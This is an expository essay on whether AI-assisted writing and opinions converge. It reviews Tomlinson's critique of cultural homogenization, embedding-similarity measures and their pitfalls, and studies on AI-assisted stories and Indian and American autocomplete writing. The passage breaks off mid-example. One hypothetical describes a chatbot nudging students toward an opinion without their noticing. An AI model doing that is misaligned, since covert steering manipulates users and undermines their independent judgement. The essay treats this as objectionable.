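# Measuring whether AI users' writing, opinions and choices converge, and judging whether that is bad

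## Tomlinson's two questions, and how convergence is measured

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft essays, write code, look for ideas and think through opinions. Because many people send similar requests to a few models, researchers have started to check whether the results are becoming more alike. Convergence means that many people's work, opinions or choices have measurably become more alike. Many authors prefer the word homogenization, which usually carries some disapproval.

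Whether convergence is happening and whether it is bad are separate questions. The distinction came up before chatbots, in an argument about Coca-Cola and American television.

### Hamelink's claim and Tomlinson's reply

The Dutch communication scholar Cees Hamelink (1983), in *Cultural Autonomy in Global Communications*, argued that the rich industrial countries were exporting their way of life and destroying the variety of the world's cultures. He called this "cultural synchronization" and held transnational companies, most of them American, chiefly responsible. Much of his opening case came from things he had noticed abroad, such as a gigantic Coca-Cola bottle in the traditional dance before a soccer match in a Mexican village, and a band in Malay costume imitating Fats Domino in Singapore. He allowed that cultures had always borrowed and had often grown richer by it, but he thought the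 number now moving toward a single pattern was unprecedented. He proposed that developing countries plan national information policies to protect their cultural autonomy.

In *Cultural Imperialism* (1991, pp. 108–113), the sociologist John Tomlinson split this claim into a factual part and a judgment. He accepted the factual part, writing on page 110 that some cultural convergence was undeniable, and new, for anyone in a position to look at the world as a whole. But Hamelink had also called the process "destructive", and Tomlinson objected that reporting the disappearance of diversity is one thing and it is "quite another to lament the fact". A lament needs reasons, and he did not think Hamelink's book gave convincing ones.

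Tomlinson's simplest point is that people want some things to be the same everywhere. He lists health care, food hygiene, schooling, honesty, toleration and democratic procedures (p. 110), which most critics of global sameness would be glad to find in every country. He sees nothing wrong with objecting to the spread of Coca-Cola while welcoming the spread of food hygiene, but he concludes that a critic who selects in this way can no longer maintain that sameness is bad in itself (p. 111).

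Hamelink objected mainly on grounds of autonomy, roughly the right of a culture to develop along its own lines. Tomlinson had already argued, on pages 95 to 97, that autonomy belongs to beings that can act, and that a culture does not act. "Culture" describes how people in a community live, and it changes when enough of them start to live differently. So the autonomy at stake must be that of persons, and if their free choices happen to converge, respect for free choice gives nobody a reason to complain. On page 97 he argued that even if every restaurant looked like McDonald's and every city like Milton Keynes, an English new town, a defender of autonomy would have to accept it, provided that people had chosen it for themselves.

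Hamelink had tried to strengthen the argument for autonomy by tying it to survival. A culture, he argued, is a society's way of coping with its surroundings, as clothing suits a climate, and the people who live there are the best judges of what works. His gravest example was powdered baby milk. Companies promoted it in poor countries, and mothers who could not read the instructions, or could not follow them hygienically, gave their children something lethal. Tomlinson accepted the harm but denied that it generalised, because most cultural borrowing is not deadly. If "survival" means instead that a culture keeps its old form, the argument is circular, because giving up the old form may be how a society copes with new surroundings.

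Hamelink hinted that such choices may not be free when he wrote that a receiving culture merely thinks it has sought the foreign influence. Tomlinson distrusted the hint because it invites a critic to overrule people about their own wants. He also pointed out, on pages 112 and 113, that even proven manipulation would be a loss of independence, and that the sameness of the result would be irrelevant. One can add that the complaint would be just as strong if advertisers had manipulated every village into wanting something different.

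Tomlinson also asked who notices the threat. Someone who travels from Mexico to Singapore to Saudi Arabia notices the same brands in each place, while someone who lives in one of them doesn't see the repetition. Tomlinson suggests that a tribesman in Kazakhstan with little interest in America is unlikely to look at his cassette player and see creeping capitalist domination (p. 109). The threat seems greatest to the person he calls the "tourist", who can compare all the cultures and enjoy their differences. People new to the spreading culture may even gain variety, since a village that offers the traveller only the usual radio programmes now offers its residents more to listen to than before (p. 113).

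The last distinction, also on page 113, is between objecting to the spread of something bad, which Tomlinson calls "uniform badness", and objecting to the spread of uniformity. Critics who find consumer culture shallow are objecting to its shallowness, which would be the same if the culture were confined to one country. They have to show what is wrong with the culture itself, and its spread is not evidence of that.

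Together these arguments put the burden of proof on the critic, who has to explain who loses from convergence. They do not show that convergence is harmless, and Tomlinson says that the critic still has to show a "downside" (p. 135). Two of the arguments also have limits. People can each choose freely and still end up with a collective result that none of them wanted, as when every commuter decides to drive and they all sit in traffic. The traffic jam is grounds for complaint even though everyone chose freely. The point about the tourist is limited too, because a pattern can be real even if the people in it can't see it, as with an outbreak that an epidemiologist can see but no single patient can.

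He may have conceded too easily that cultures were converging. In a later essay for BBVA OpenMind, Tomlinson kept the two questions apart but called the old prediction of a homogenized world culture "almost touchingly naïve". He observed that most of the debate had relied on impressions and anecdotes because hard evidence was lacking. By then he could cite a 2009 study by the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, which used surveys of people's values taken in 93 countries between 1981 and 2007. It found that national differences in outlook had persisted even among rich countries that shared a great deal of trade and television. A count of Coca-Cola signs and a survey of values can both be right, because they measure different things.

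### The same two questions about AI users

Claims about AI often combine description and judgment as closely as "cultural synchronization" did. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) begins its argument about how researchers should evaluate models with "AI is flattening culture." "Flattening" can mean that expressions are becoming more alike and also imply that something valuable is being lost.

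The descriptive question is whether convergence is happening, in what, among whom and by how much. The normative question is whether that convergence is bad, harmless or good, for whom and why. Judging convergence from the facts also requires a value premise, which gives the reason this convergence should count for or against. Some authors rely on the premise that diversity is good in itself, to which Tomlinson replied on page 98 by asking "a good thing for whom?". Many other premises are possible.

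Suppose thirty students run their essays through the same chatbot, and the essays come back more alike. If the chatbot only corrected their spelling, hardly anyone will mind, as in the case of food hygiene. If the students considered the chatbot's wording and preferred it, respect for their choices gives no reason to object. If the chatbot nudged them toward an opinion without their noticing, there is reason to object to the nudging rather than to the similarity. The teacher who reads all thirty essays sees a similarity that no single student sees, and a student writing in a second language may find she has more ways of putting things than before.

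Suppose the chatbot gave all thirty students the same false date for a battle. Following Tomlinson, one would say the problem is the false date. That seems right but incomplete, because students who share a mistake can't correct one another in class as they could if their mistakes differed. So a person may object to uniformity, without thinking it bad in itself, because it makes some other bad thing worse or harder to repair. That objection is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the shared content is wrong and that variety would have exposed the error.

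### Four things that can converge

The word "flattening" also doesn't specify what is becoming flat. Researchers have studied at least four different things under this heading, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intra-model repetition, where one model gives similar answers when asked the same question many times, from inter-model homogeneity, where models from different companies give similar answers. If one model repeats itself, its users will tend to receive similar text, but some of them could avoid this by switching to a competitor. Switching will not help much if the competitors' models give much the same answers.

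Neither finding involves anything a user wrote, yet Jiang and colleagues present theirs as a warning about the homogenization of human thought. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this warning amounts to a claim that model text is narrower than the human expression it will replace. Testing that claim would require human answers to the same questions, which Jiang and colleagues did not collect.

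A third thing to compare is the finished work of many users. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenization as reduced diversity across users' outputs, which may become similar in their claims, themes, examples, narrative elements or phrasing. The effect depends partly on what users take from the model. Writers who take only punctuation from a repetitive model will produce work as individual as before, while a model with varied answers can still lead to similar essays if everybody keeps the first suggestion. Some features can also converge without others. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared code submitted to online contests and found that its literal wording had become more alike, but found no evidence that the approaches to the problem had.

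*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) lists reduced variety across writers' texts and the steering of users toward viewpoints the model favours as separate effects. The first concerns finished work and the second what users think, and they are easy to confuse. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) defines homogenization as a convergence of students' "thinking patterns", but in the next lines treats it as how similar an essay has become to every other student's. A student can submit a chatbot's argument without believing it, or be persuaded by a chatbot and write nothing. To learn what people think, researchers have to ask them, preferably some time afterwards and without the chatbot at hand.

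Scholars of globalization faced this problem with consumer goods. Tomlinson reports in *Globalization and Cultural Identity* that critics of the cultural imperialism thesis now commonly argue that one cannot easily infer a deeper cultural impact from the presence of these goods. Drawing conclusions about people from essays that a chatbot helped them write involves the same kind of inference, although an essay is better evidence about its author than a soft drink is about its buyer, since the author at least put her name to it.

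### Mean pairwise similarity

Most attempts to measure convergence in texts rely on a single number. To get it, researchers first use a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds of numbers. The numbers work like map coordinates, but in many more dimensions, and texts with similar meaning lie close together. Researchers then usually compare two texts by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists. They multiply the lists position by position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Lists that point the same way score 1, and lists at a right angle score 0.

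With a set of texts, one does this for every pair and takes the average. The result is the mean pairwise similarity, and a rise in it means convergence. Here are three texts, A, B and C, before and after an AI system has edited them:

| Pair | Before AI editing | After AI editing |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The texts have converged by 0.2. For n texts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred essays make 4,950 comparisons.

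Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, first scored each essay by its average similarity to all other essays on the same topic, then averaged those scores over the whole set. In the example, A starts at 0.3, B at 0.4 and C at 0.5, which again gives an average of 0.4. After editing, their scores are 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65. With separate scores, one can also see which text changed most. Here it was A, which had the least in common with the others at the start. For their main comparison, Padmakumar and He measured the similarity of each pair by counting shared sequences of words instead of using embeddings.

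For very large sets there is a shortcut, which Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, write out. Scale every embedding to length 1, add them all up into one long list s, and multiply s by itself position by position. The mean pairwise similarity is then

(s · s − n) / (n(n − 1)).

For the three unedited texts, s · s is 5.4, and (5.4 − 3)/6 = 0.4. This formula let Liu and Shu process six million Reddit comments without comparing every pair. With many texts, the result is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. This is a weakness, because anything that all the texts share raises the result, whether or not it has to do with ideas.

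### What the number leaves out

Very different sets of texts can have the same average similarity. Three texts whose pairs all score 0.6 have the same mean as three texts with one pair at 0.9 and two at 0.45, where two texts are near-copies and the third stands apart. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a sharper example using average distance, so a higher score means more diversity. Sixteen points in a square, with four on each corner, have an average distance of 0.91. If the points are spread evenly over the square, the average falls to 0.71. Applied to essays, this measure would score a class with four opinions, each repeated word for word by four students, as more diverse than a class with sixteen different opinions.

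Other formulas have different faults. Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed three properties that a diversity measure should have: the score should rise when items move apart, replacing a duplicate with any non-duplicate should raise the score, and small changes in the distances should change the score only slightly. None of the fourteen existing measures they examined has all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute to be practical. Researchers measuring convergence therefore have to choose which fault to accept, which raises the question of how value-free a measure can be.

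A second difficulty is that the scale of the similarity score depends on the embedding model. Liu and Shu drew random pairs of comments from their Reddit data and scored them with three widely used models. The average score was 0.92 with DeBERTa, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet. So the 0.6 in the table would mean that texts are much less alike than random pairs with DeBERTa, slightly more alike with BGE, and much more alike with mpnet.

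Text length alone can also change average similarity. Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments and cut each to its first 10 words, then to 20, and so on up to 150. The writers and topics stayed the same, but average similarity under DeBERTa rose from 0.904 to 0.968.

That had already produced a false finding. Liu had earlier reported that comments by conservative users of a Reddit forum became more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, while comments by liberal users in a sister forum barely changed. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and their similarity score had been falling too. When the comments stopped getting shorter, the score stopped falling. The analysis had extended the old downward trend into the following years, so the levelling-off looked like a rise.

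Liu and Shu tested this explanation with a placebo. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and any group, and reran the analysis. The placebo reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. They found the reverse pattern on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where answers on two technical sites grew longer after ChatGPT's release and seemed to converge. The placebo showed an even larger jump than the real answers did.

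Shared news has a similar effect. Liu and Shu picked thirty American political events in advance and found that comments in different discussion threads became more alike during the week of the event and the week after. The effect was gone by the sixth week. People were discussing the same event, but the researchers found no sign that they were discussing it in more similar ways.

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 older studies that measure likeness with embeddings and found the risk mainly in those that follow a platform over time or use embedding models not trained to compare sentences. They rated no study as exposed if it compared groups at a single point in time with a suitable embedding model. These ratings are their own judgement, based on published methods, and they re-measured only two platforms. Still, the truncation test is hard to dispute, because only length changed. They advise researchers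 to publish the score of random pairs, compare texts of similar length, run the placebo, separate a shared topic from a shared way of talking about it, and repeat the analysis with several embedding models.

### The baseline

Even a sound similarity score means little without a baseline, which shows how alike the items would have been without the suspected cause. As Schaeffer and colleagues put it, "Homogeneity is a comparative property". In the table, the obvious baseline is the 0.4 from before the editing. But if a human copy-editor would have brought the same three texts to 0.55, editing of any kind would account for most of the rise, and only 0.05 would be specific to the AI.

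The choice of baseline can decide the result. Jiang and colleagues reported that one model's answers to the same open-ended question typically had an average similarity above 0.8, and for reference gave the score for randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced that low figure, getting about 0.11 for answers to unrelated questions, but answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question scored 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.8 looks like near-total repetition when compared with 0.11, but only a modest excess when compared with 0.72. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale and no longer as a matched baseline.

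For users' work, the most convincing baseline is a group of people who do the same task at the same time without AI. Padmakumar and He used such a group and found that essays written with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, were more alike than solo writers' essays on the same topics. Before-and-after studies are less convincing because people's writing changes for many reasons. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found that conservatives and liberals on the Reddit forums had moved closer to each other, but this happened between 2019 and 2022 and stopped before ChatGPT arrived.

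With a fair baseline and a sound measure, researchers can answer the descriptive question, but that does not settle the normative one. Information about quality does not settle it either because, as *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* points out, an essay's quality and its similarity to other essays are separate questions. If texts A, B and C are operating instructions for the same machine, the factory manager who ordered the editing would be pleased with the move from 0.4 to 0.6. If they are three newspapers' editorials on the same election, a reader who buys all three to hear different opinions would have reason to complain, even if the editing improved each one.

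## Short stories written with ideas from AI

AI help can improve each person's work while making people's work less varied overall. Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured both effects in one experiment with very short stories, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Arguments about whether AI makes people's work more alike now usually start from their result.

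### The experiment

Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned 95 people to write without AI, 100 to a group that could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and 98 to a group that could ask for up to five. Every request used the same prompt, which asked for a three-sentence summary of a story on the writer's topic. Writers could read the ideas but not paste them in. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did so.

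Another 600 people then read six stories each and rated them on nine-point scales, without knowing that some of the writers had been able to use AI. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered whether a story suited its readers, could grow into a book and might interest a publisher. Stories by writers who were offered one AI idea scored 5.4 percent higher on novelty and 3.7 percent higher on usefulness than stories by writers who were offered none. When writers were offered five, the gains were 8.1 percent for novelty and 9.0 percent for usefulness.

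Most of the gain went to the less creative writers. Before starting, everyone took a quick creativity test, listing ten words as different from each other as possible. Raters judged the low scorers' stories up to 26.6 percent better written when the writers had access to five ideas. This brought them level with the high scorers, whose stories hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that the ideas made any story better than what the most creative people wrote alone.

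To measure how alike the stories were, the study turned each one into an embedding and averaged the embeddings of all the other stories in the same group. The score was the cosine between the story and that average, multiplied by 100. This is similar to mean pairwise similarity, but it compares each story with the average of the others instead of with each one in turn. One AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and five ideas raised it by 0.72.

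Those numbers look tiny, so Doshi and Hauser compared them with the gap between the least and most typical unaided stories, which was 8.10 points. The 0.87-point change is 10.7 percent of that gap, and the figure for five ideas is 8.9 percent. The average story therefore moved toward the centre by about a tenth of the gap. This doesn't mean that the stories became 10.7 percent more alike or lost a tenth of their variety. The gap depends on two extreme stories, so a single very strange one would have widened it and made the same convergence look smaller.

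This probably happened because writers stayed close to the idea they had read. Stories by people who could ask for AI ideas scored about 4 points closer to those ideas than unaided stories did. Nobody could reword the request or argue with the model, so the experiment shows what happens when a hundred people send the model the same request.

### Nineteen studies together

The finding has held up with other tasks. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. A shorter conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted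 piece would be closer to its peers than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small. They also checked whether it arose because journals prefer positive results and found that it did not.

*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), a news report with comments from both researchers, describes how they sorted the experiments into open-ended lists (such as uses for a paperclip), idea generation for a set problem (such as better public transport), writing, and visual art. Convergence was strongest in idea generation, which makes sense if a set problem has a few obvious solutions that a model will suggest to everybody. Studies of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also showed a small loss of variety, though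 only a few such studies exist.

Convergence that lasts after people stop using AI would be harder to undo, which matters a great deal in judging how bad it is. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks in a seven-day experiment, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT users did better for five days. When they had to work without it, on the seventh day and again a month later, their performance fell back to its starting level, but their ideas remained more alike. The sample was small, and the students may have remembered the kinds of answers ChatGPT gave. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found some carry-over in the few studies that later tested people on new tasks, but they describe that evidence as preliminary.

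### Student essays and the wording of the request

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* has the largest and most artificial of these datasets. It used GPT-5-mini to rewrite 1,375 school essays, on car-free cities and the American electoral college, three times each. One prompt asked only for an improvement, another asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and a third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored the originals and the rewrites. The average score rose from 2.69 on a six-point scale to between 4.23 and 4.74.

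The variance in scores for cohesion, or how well the paragraphs connect, fell by 68 to 78 percent, depending on the prompt. With the prompt for a general improvement, the weakest third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. The two vague prompts cut the variance in depth of argument by about half, while the prompt for counterarguments increased it by 89 percent and also produced the highest average depth. The number of viewpoints in an essay varied more after all three kinds of rewriting, though only slightly more with the counterargument prompt.

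No students took part in the rewriting, and no person graded the results. If GPT-5 tends to give any tidy machine prose about a 4 for cohesion, that alone would produce much of the bunching. Two essays can also both earn a 4 for cohesion without sharing any ideas. The convergence was mostly in a skill that teachers want every student to have, much like Tomlinson's food hygiene, and the researchers say that a higher minimum for cohesion may be good for students.

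The change in structural originality gives better grounds for complaint. With the plain request for improvement, scores for the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while scores for the 505 least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Far more essays gained than lost, but a critic could reasonably say that the 34 most original essays were the ones worth protecting.

### Variety as a shared resource

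That critic needs a premise about what is valuable, and Doshi and Hauser supply one when they compare their result to a social dilemma, such as commuters each deciding to drive and all sitting in traffic. In this argument, the variety of stories in circulation is a shared resource that readers choose from and later writers borrow from.

Suppose a writer gains g by using the tool, but her slightly more typical story means that each of the n people who draw on the stock, including her, loses a small amount c. She will use the tool whenever g is larger than c, but the group loses overall whenever n × c is larger than g. If she gains 10 and each of 5,000 people loses 0.01, the total loss is 50. She would hardly notice her own share, and every other writer is in the same position.

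This is an objection to uniformity itself, and it holds even if every story is good and every writer chose the tool freely. Tomlinson thought that critics of uniformity had given no good ground for such an objection, and he asked whom diversity is good for. The stock of stories provides a ground, because its diversity is good for readers and later writers. But the argument depends on those people actually losing something, so it needs a measurement of c.

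*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) extends the argument from stories to thinking in general. It argues that groups reason well because their members differ, and quotes John Stuart Mill's view that a person approaches full knowledge of a subject only by hearing every variety of opinion on it. One mechanism it cites is the wisdom of crowds, where the errors of different people cancel out. Suppose two people guess that a 100-kilogram pig weighs 80 and 120 kilograms. Each is off by 20, but their average is exactly right. If both then take the same advice and guess 90, each guess is closer to the true weight, but their average is now off by 10.

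The example works because the pig has a true weight. A story has no correct answer for errors to cancel around, so the argument for stories has to rely on readers' differing tastes, or on new work coming from unusual combinations of old work. Sourati and colleagues also cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and simulated problem solvers in 2004 to show that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best ones. That establishes that variety can matter so much, but it gives no estimate of how often it does among people, let alone in fiction.

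Sourati and colleagues accept that too much variety makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can protect people from prejudice against their dialect. They also give a concrete example of harm from lost variety. Early Alzheimer's disease can show in a person's writing, through dropped articles and simplified grammar, and a chatbot that tidies the writing could remove these warning signs. This would harm identifiable people, but the harm comes from erasing one signal and would be as serious if nobody else's writing had changed.

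### Has anyone measured the loss?

The experiments have measured g fairly well but c hardly at all. Doshi and Hauser's raters judged stories one at a time, and none read one group's whole collection to judge whether it had become monotonous.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after AI writing tools spread. The ideas had converged, yet raters found the later essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together. Moon and colleagues suggest that the models vary the wording while narrowing the ideas. If that's right, readers may not notice a loss that still matters to them, for instance when an admissions officer tries to tell applicants apart. But a critic who argues this can't rely on readers' own reports and has to show the harm in some other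 way.

The best evidence on later invention is the finding in *When ChatGPT is gone* that students' ideas stayed similar for a month, though it doesn't show whether anyone built on those ideas. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, looked at the best ideas, reasoning that innovation depends on those more than on the average. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class, and readers rated the metaphors from 0 to 100. For people writing in a second language, AI suggestions raised novelty only among the weakest fifth or so of the metaphors. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas improve the weakest work but not the best. Their results are slightly better for AI than that, since native speakers gained 4.5 points near the top as well as 7.5 near the bottom. The best metaphors did not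 get worse in either group, so the study is evidence that AI can fail to improve the best ideas, while harm to invention remains a prediction.

### Better stories or more kinds of story

Suppose there are three kinds of story, all of quality 5. Each reader has a favourite kind that is worth 2 extra points to them, and a third of readers favour each kind. Now suppose AI help makes every story the same kind and raises its quality to 6.

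| Average enjoyment | Three kinds, quality 5 | One kind, quality 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers handed a story at random | 5.67 | 6.67 |
| Readers who pick their favourite kind | 7 | 6.67 |

Readers who get their stories at random rate them one point higher, while readers who choose their stories are slightly worse off. An experiment that assigns stories to raters at random can detect only the improvement. If quality in the example had risen to 6.5 instead of 6, choosers would have gained too, with an average of 7.17. Doshi and Hauser's stories moved only a little toward the centre and did not all become one kind, and their ratings rose by 8 or 9 percent, so readers of those stories probably benefited. Much stronger convergence could reverse that.

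*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* is a rare attempt to put the trade into a formula. The researchers produced stories in stages, with a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. When GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did every stage, raters gave the final stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, against 4.35 when people did everything. On a diversity scale of one minus the average similarity to other stories from the same prompt, the AI stories scored 0.19 and the human ones 0.53. The researchers then put one person into an otherwise automated process and scored each arrangement as

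U = u × (diversity) + (1 − u) × (creativity),

with both quantities in standardised units and u as the weight on diversity. If u is below 0.199, the person should review the AI's drafts. Between 0.199 and 0.502, the person should write the plan, and above 0.502 the person should do the revising.

The formula expresses the value judgement as a single number but doesn't determine what that number should be. A publisher of one anthology and a platform hosting a million stories could accept all the measurements and sensibly choose different weights. Standardising the scores involves a second judgement, because one unit of diversity is one standard deviation among the arrangements the researchers chose to compare, and a different set would change the exchange rate. The four arrangements also did not differ reliably in creativity, so the exact thresholds depend on small differences.

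### Getting the variety back

The choice between quality and variety is easier if a change in method can preserve both. In the staged stories, a human plan raised diversity from 0.19 to 0.358 with no reliable loss in creativity, and much of the gain remained after the AI's rewriting. Dong and Yakura found a similar effect with metaphors. People who received ready-made metaphors from GPT-4o produced a more uniform set, but people who wrote their own metaphor and used the model only to explain it kept nearly all the variety of the unaided writers, although the explanations became more alike.

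Rewarding originality can also make AI-assisted writing more varied. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people converse freely with GPT-5 mini while writing either a short story or a sales pitch for a camera, and paid bonuses for originality or for technical quality. The model's complete drafts were very similar, with many stories opening with someone waking up, but people usually edited them. Participants paid for originality kept less of the AI's text and wrote more varied pitches. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference could be due to chance. Their work had slightly lower technical quality, and their AI-assisted writing was still more alike than writing by people working alone. These results somewhat weaken the shared-resource argument, which assumes that writers gain as much from a typical story as from an unusual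 one. When editors or readers reward distinctiveness, writers have their own reason to avoid the obvious idea.

Changing the prompt or giving the model a persona has had mixed results. The counterargument prompt made the depth of student essays more varied, at least by GPT-5's scoring. But when Dong and Yakura had three models write metaphors in the persona of each real participant, matched on age, education, first language and politics, the best model reached only 75.3 percent of the unaided writers' diversity. Diversity rose when personas of participants who had worked in another language also wrote in that language and then translated. It also rose with temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Neither change brought a coherent set of metaphors up to the human range, and in the one configuration that came close, about one word in seven was gibberish. Sourati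 and colleagues cite similar failures with personas and temperature in college admissions essays written entirely by models.

These persona tests were harder because the personas replaced the human writers instead of helping them. Personas did better when they only supplied ideas. *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman, 2025) modified Doshi and Hauser's experiment so that the plot ideas came from ten distinct AI personas, and the loss of diversity disappeared. Doshi and Hauser had sent the model the same request for every writer on a topic, which probably caused much of the convergence they measured.

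## Indian and American writers using the same autocomplete

Doshi and Hauser recruited all their story writers in Britain, so their study could not test whether one country's writers were becoming more like another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They gave Indian and American writers the same autocomplete and looked at which group's writing became more like the other's.

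### The experiment

The researchers used Prolific to recruit 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in only one country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete, and the rest wrote without it. When a writer paused, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept with Tab or ignore by typing on. The researchers did not ask the model for American suggestions, but in a trial run it made Western ones until the text written so far pointed to India.

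Agarwal and colleagues turned the texts into embeddings and compared every pair on the same topic. Within each country, texts written with autocomplete were more alike than texts written without it, by 0.26 of a standard deviation in India and 0.33 in the United States. Those two increases did not differ reliably. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 without autocomplete and 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 of a standard deviation. All the groups wrote at about the same length, so the length effect that Liu and Shu found probably doesn't explain these increases. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results. The comparison between countries treats 6,960 pairs as separate observations, but 118 people wrote all the texts and each text appears in at least 24 pairs.

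A similarity score is symmetric, so it can't show which group's writing changed. The researchers therefore compared Indians using autocomplete with Americans writing alone, and Americans using autocomplete with Indians writing alone. Both pairs were more alike than the two groups writing alone, by 0.22 of a standard deviation when the Indians had autocomplete and 0.12 when the Americans had it. So each group moved toward the other's ordinary writing, and the Indians seem to have moved further.

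Some of that gap may come from heavier use. About 53 percent of the characters in the Indian writers' finished texts came from the model, against 42 percent for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as part of the finding, because people in some countries trust AI more than people in others, and a tool's effect on a group depends on how much the group uses it. That is reasonable for learning what autocomplete does to Indian writing in practice, but the gap doesn't show that a given amount of AI text changes an Indian essay more than an American one.

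The abstract also reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, which is easy to misread as a greater saving of time. With autocomplete, Indians finished a task in 180 seconds instead of 278, a saving of 35 percent, and Americans in 161 seconds instead of 232, a saving of 30 percent. The difference between these savings could be chance. Americans came out ahead only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of suggestions a person had accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions, which lowered their score on this measure.

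### Pizza, Diwali and biryani

The model's first food suggestion to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Most writers chose something else. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with autocomplete and in none written without it. Christmas was chosen by 3 of 24 writers without autocomplete and 5 of 36 with it, nearly the same share.

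The paper reports that the share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54 percent without autocomplete (13 of 24) to 44 percent with it (16 of 36). But its appendix, which lists every choice, shows that 23 of the 36 wrote about an Indian, so the share rose to 64 percent. The 16 is the number of different Indian names, and five people wrote about the same one, the actor Shah Rukh Khan.

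Autocomplete changed how Indian writers described their food and festivals more than which ones they wrote about. One writer without autocomplete described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows at Diwali. A writer with autocomplete also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but ended with "joyous celebrations" and a time of "happiness and warmth". An unaided essay on biryani explained the Malabar style, with nutmeg, and the raita, lemon pickle and date chutney that go with it. An essay written with autocomplete said biryani had "rich flavors and spices" and melted in the mouth. Agarwal and colleagues interpret these changes as Indians describing their own culture from a Western point of view. They selected the examples by hand and don't count how often such changes occurred. One of their examples doesn't fit the pattern, because an essay on Ugadi,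 a new year festival in southern India, still included its prayers and ritual dish when written with autocomplete.

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) gave Indian writers the same tasks with suggestions from Sarvam-M, a model that an Indian company trained for Indian languages. The resulting texts were only slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing than texts written with GPT-4o, with average scores of 0.575 and 0.559. Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but it described festivals in the same stock phrases, and it suggested a barbecue to someone writing about Indian Independence Day. The unaided and GPT-4o groups had 24 and 36 writers, as in the first experiment, so the two papers may share data. Since the Americans' texts also became more alike, "generic" may describe the style better than "Western".

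### Variety within groups and between them

Similarity rose both within and between the countries, and the two increases can mean different things. Within-group diversity is how much members of a group differ from each other, and between-group diversity is how much the groups differ on average.

Suppose one could place every writer on a single scale, from very indirect to very direct, and that there are two groups of equal size. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For two equal groups,

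total variance = average variance within the groups + (half the distance between the group means)².

If the group means are 2 and 6 and the variance within each group is 4, half the distance between the means is 2, its square is 4, and the total is 8. Here are three ways for that total to shrink:

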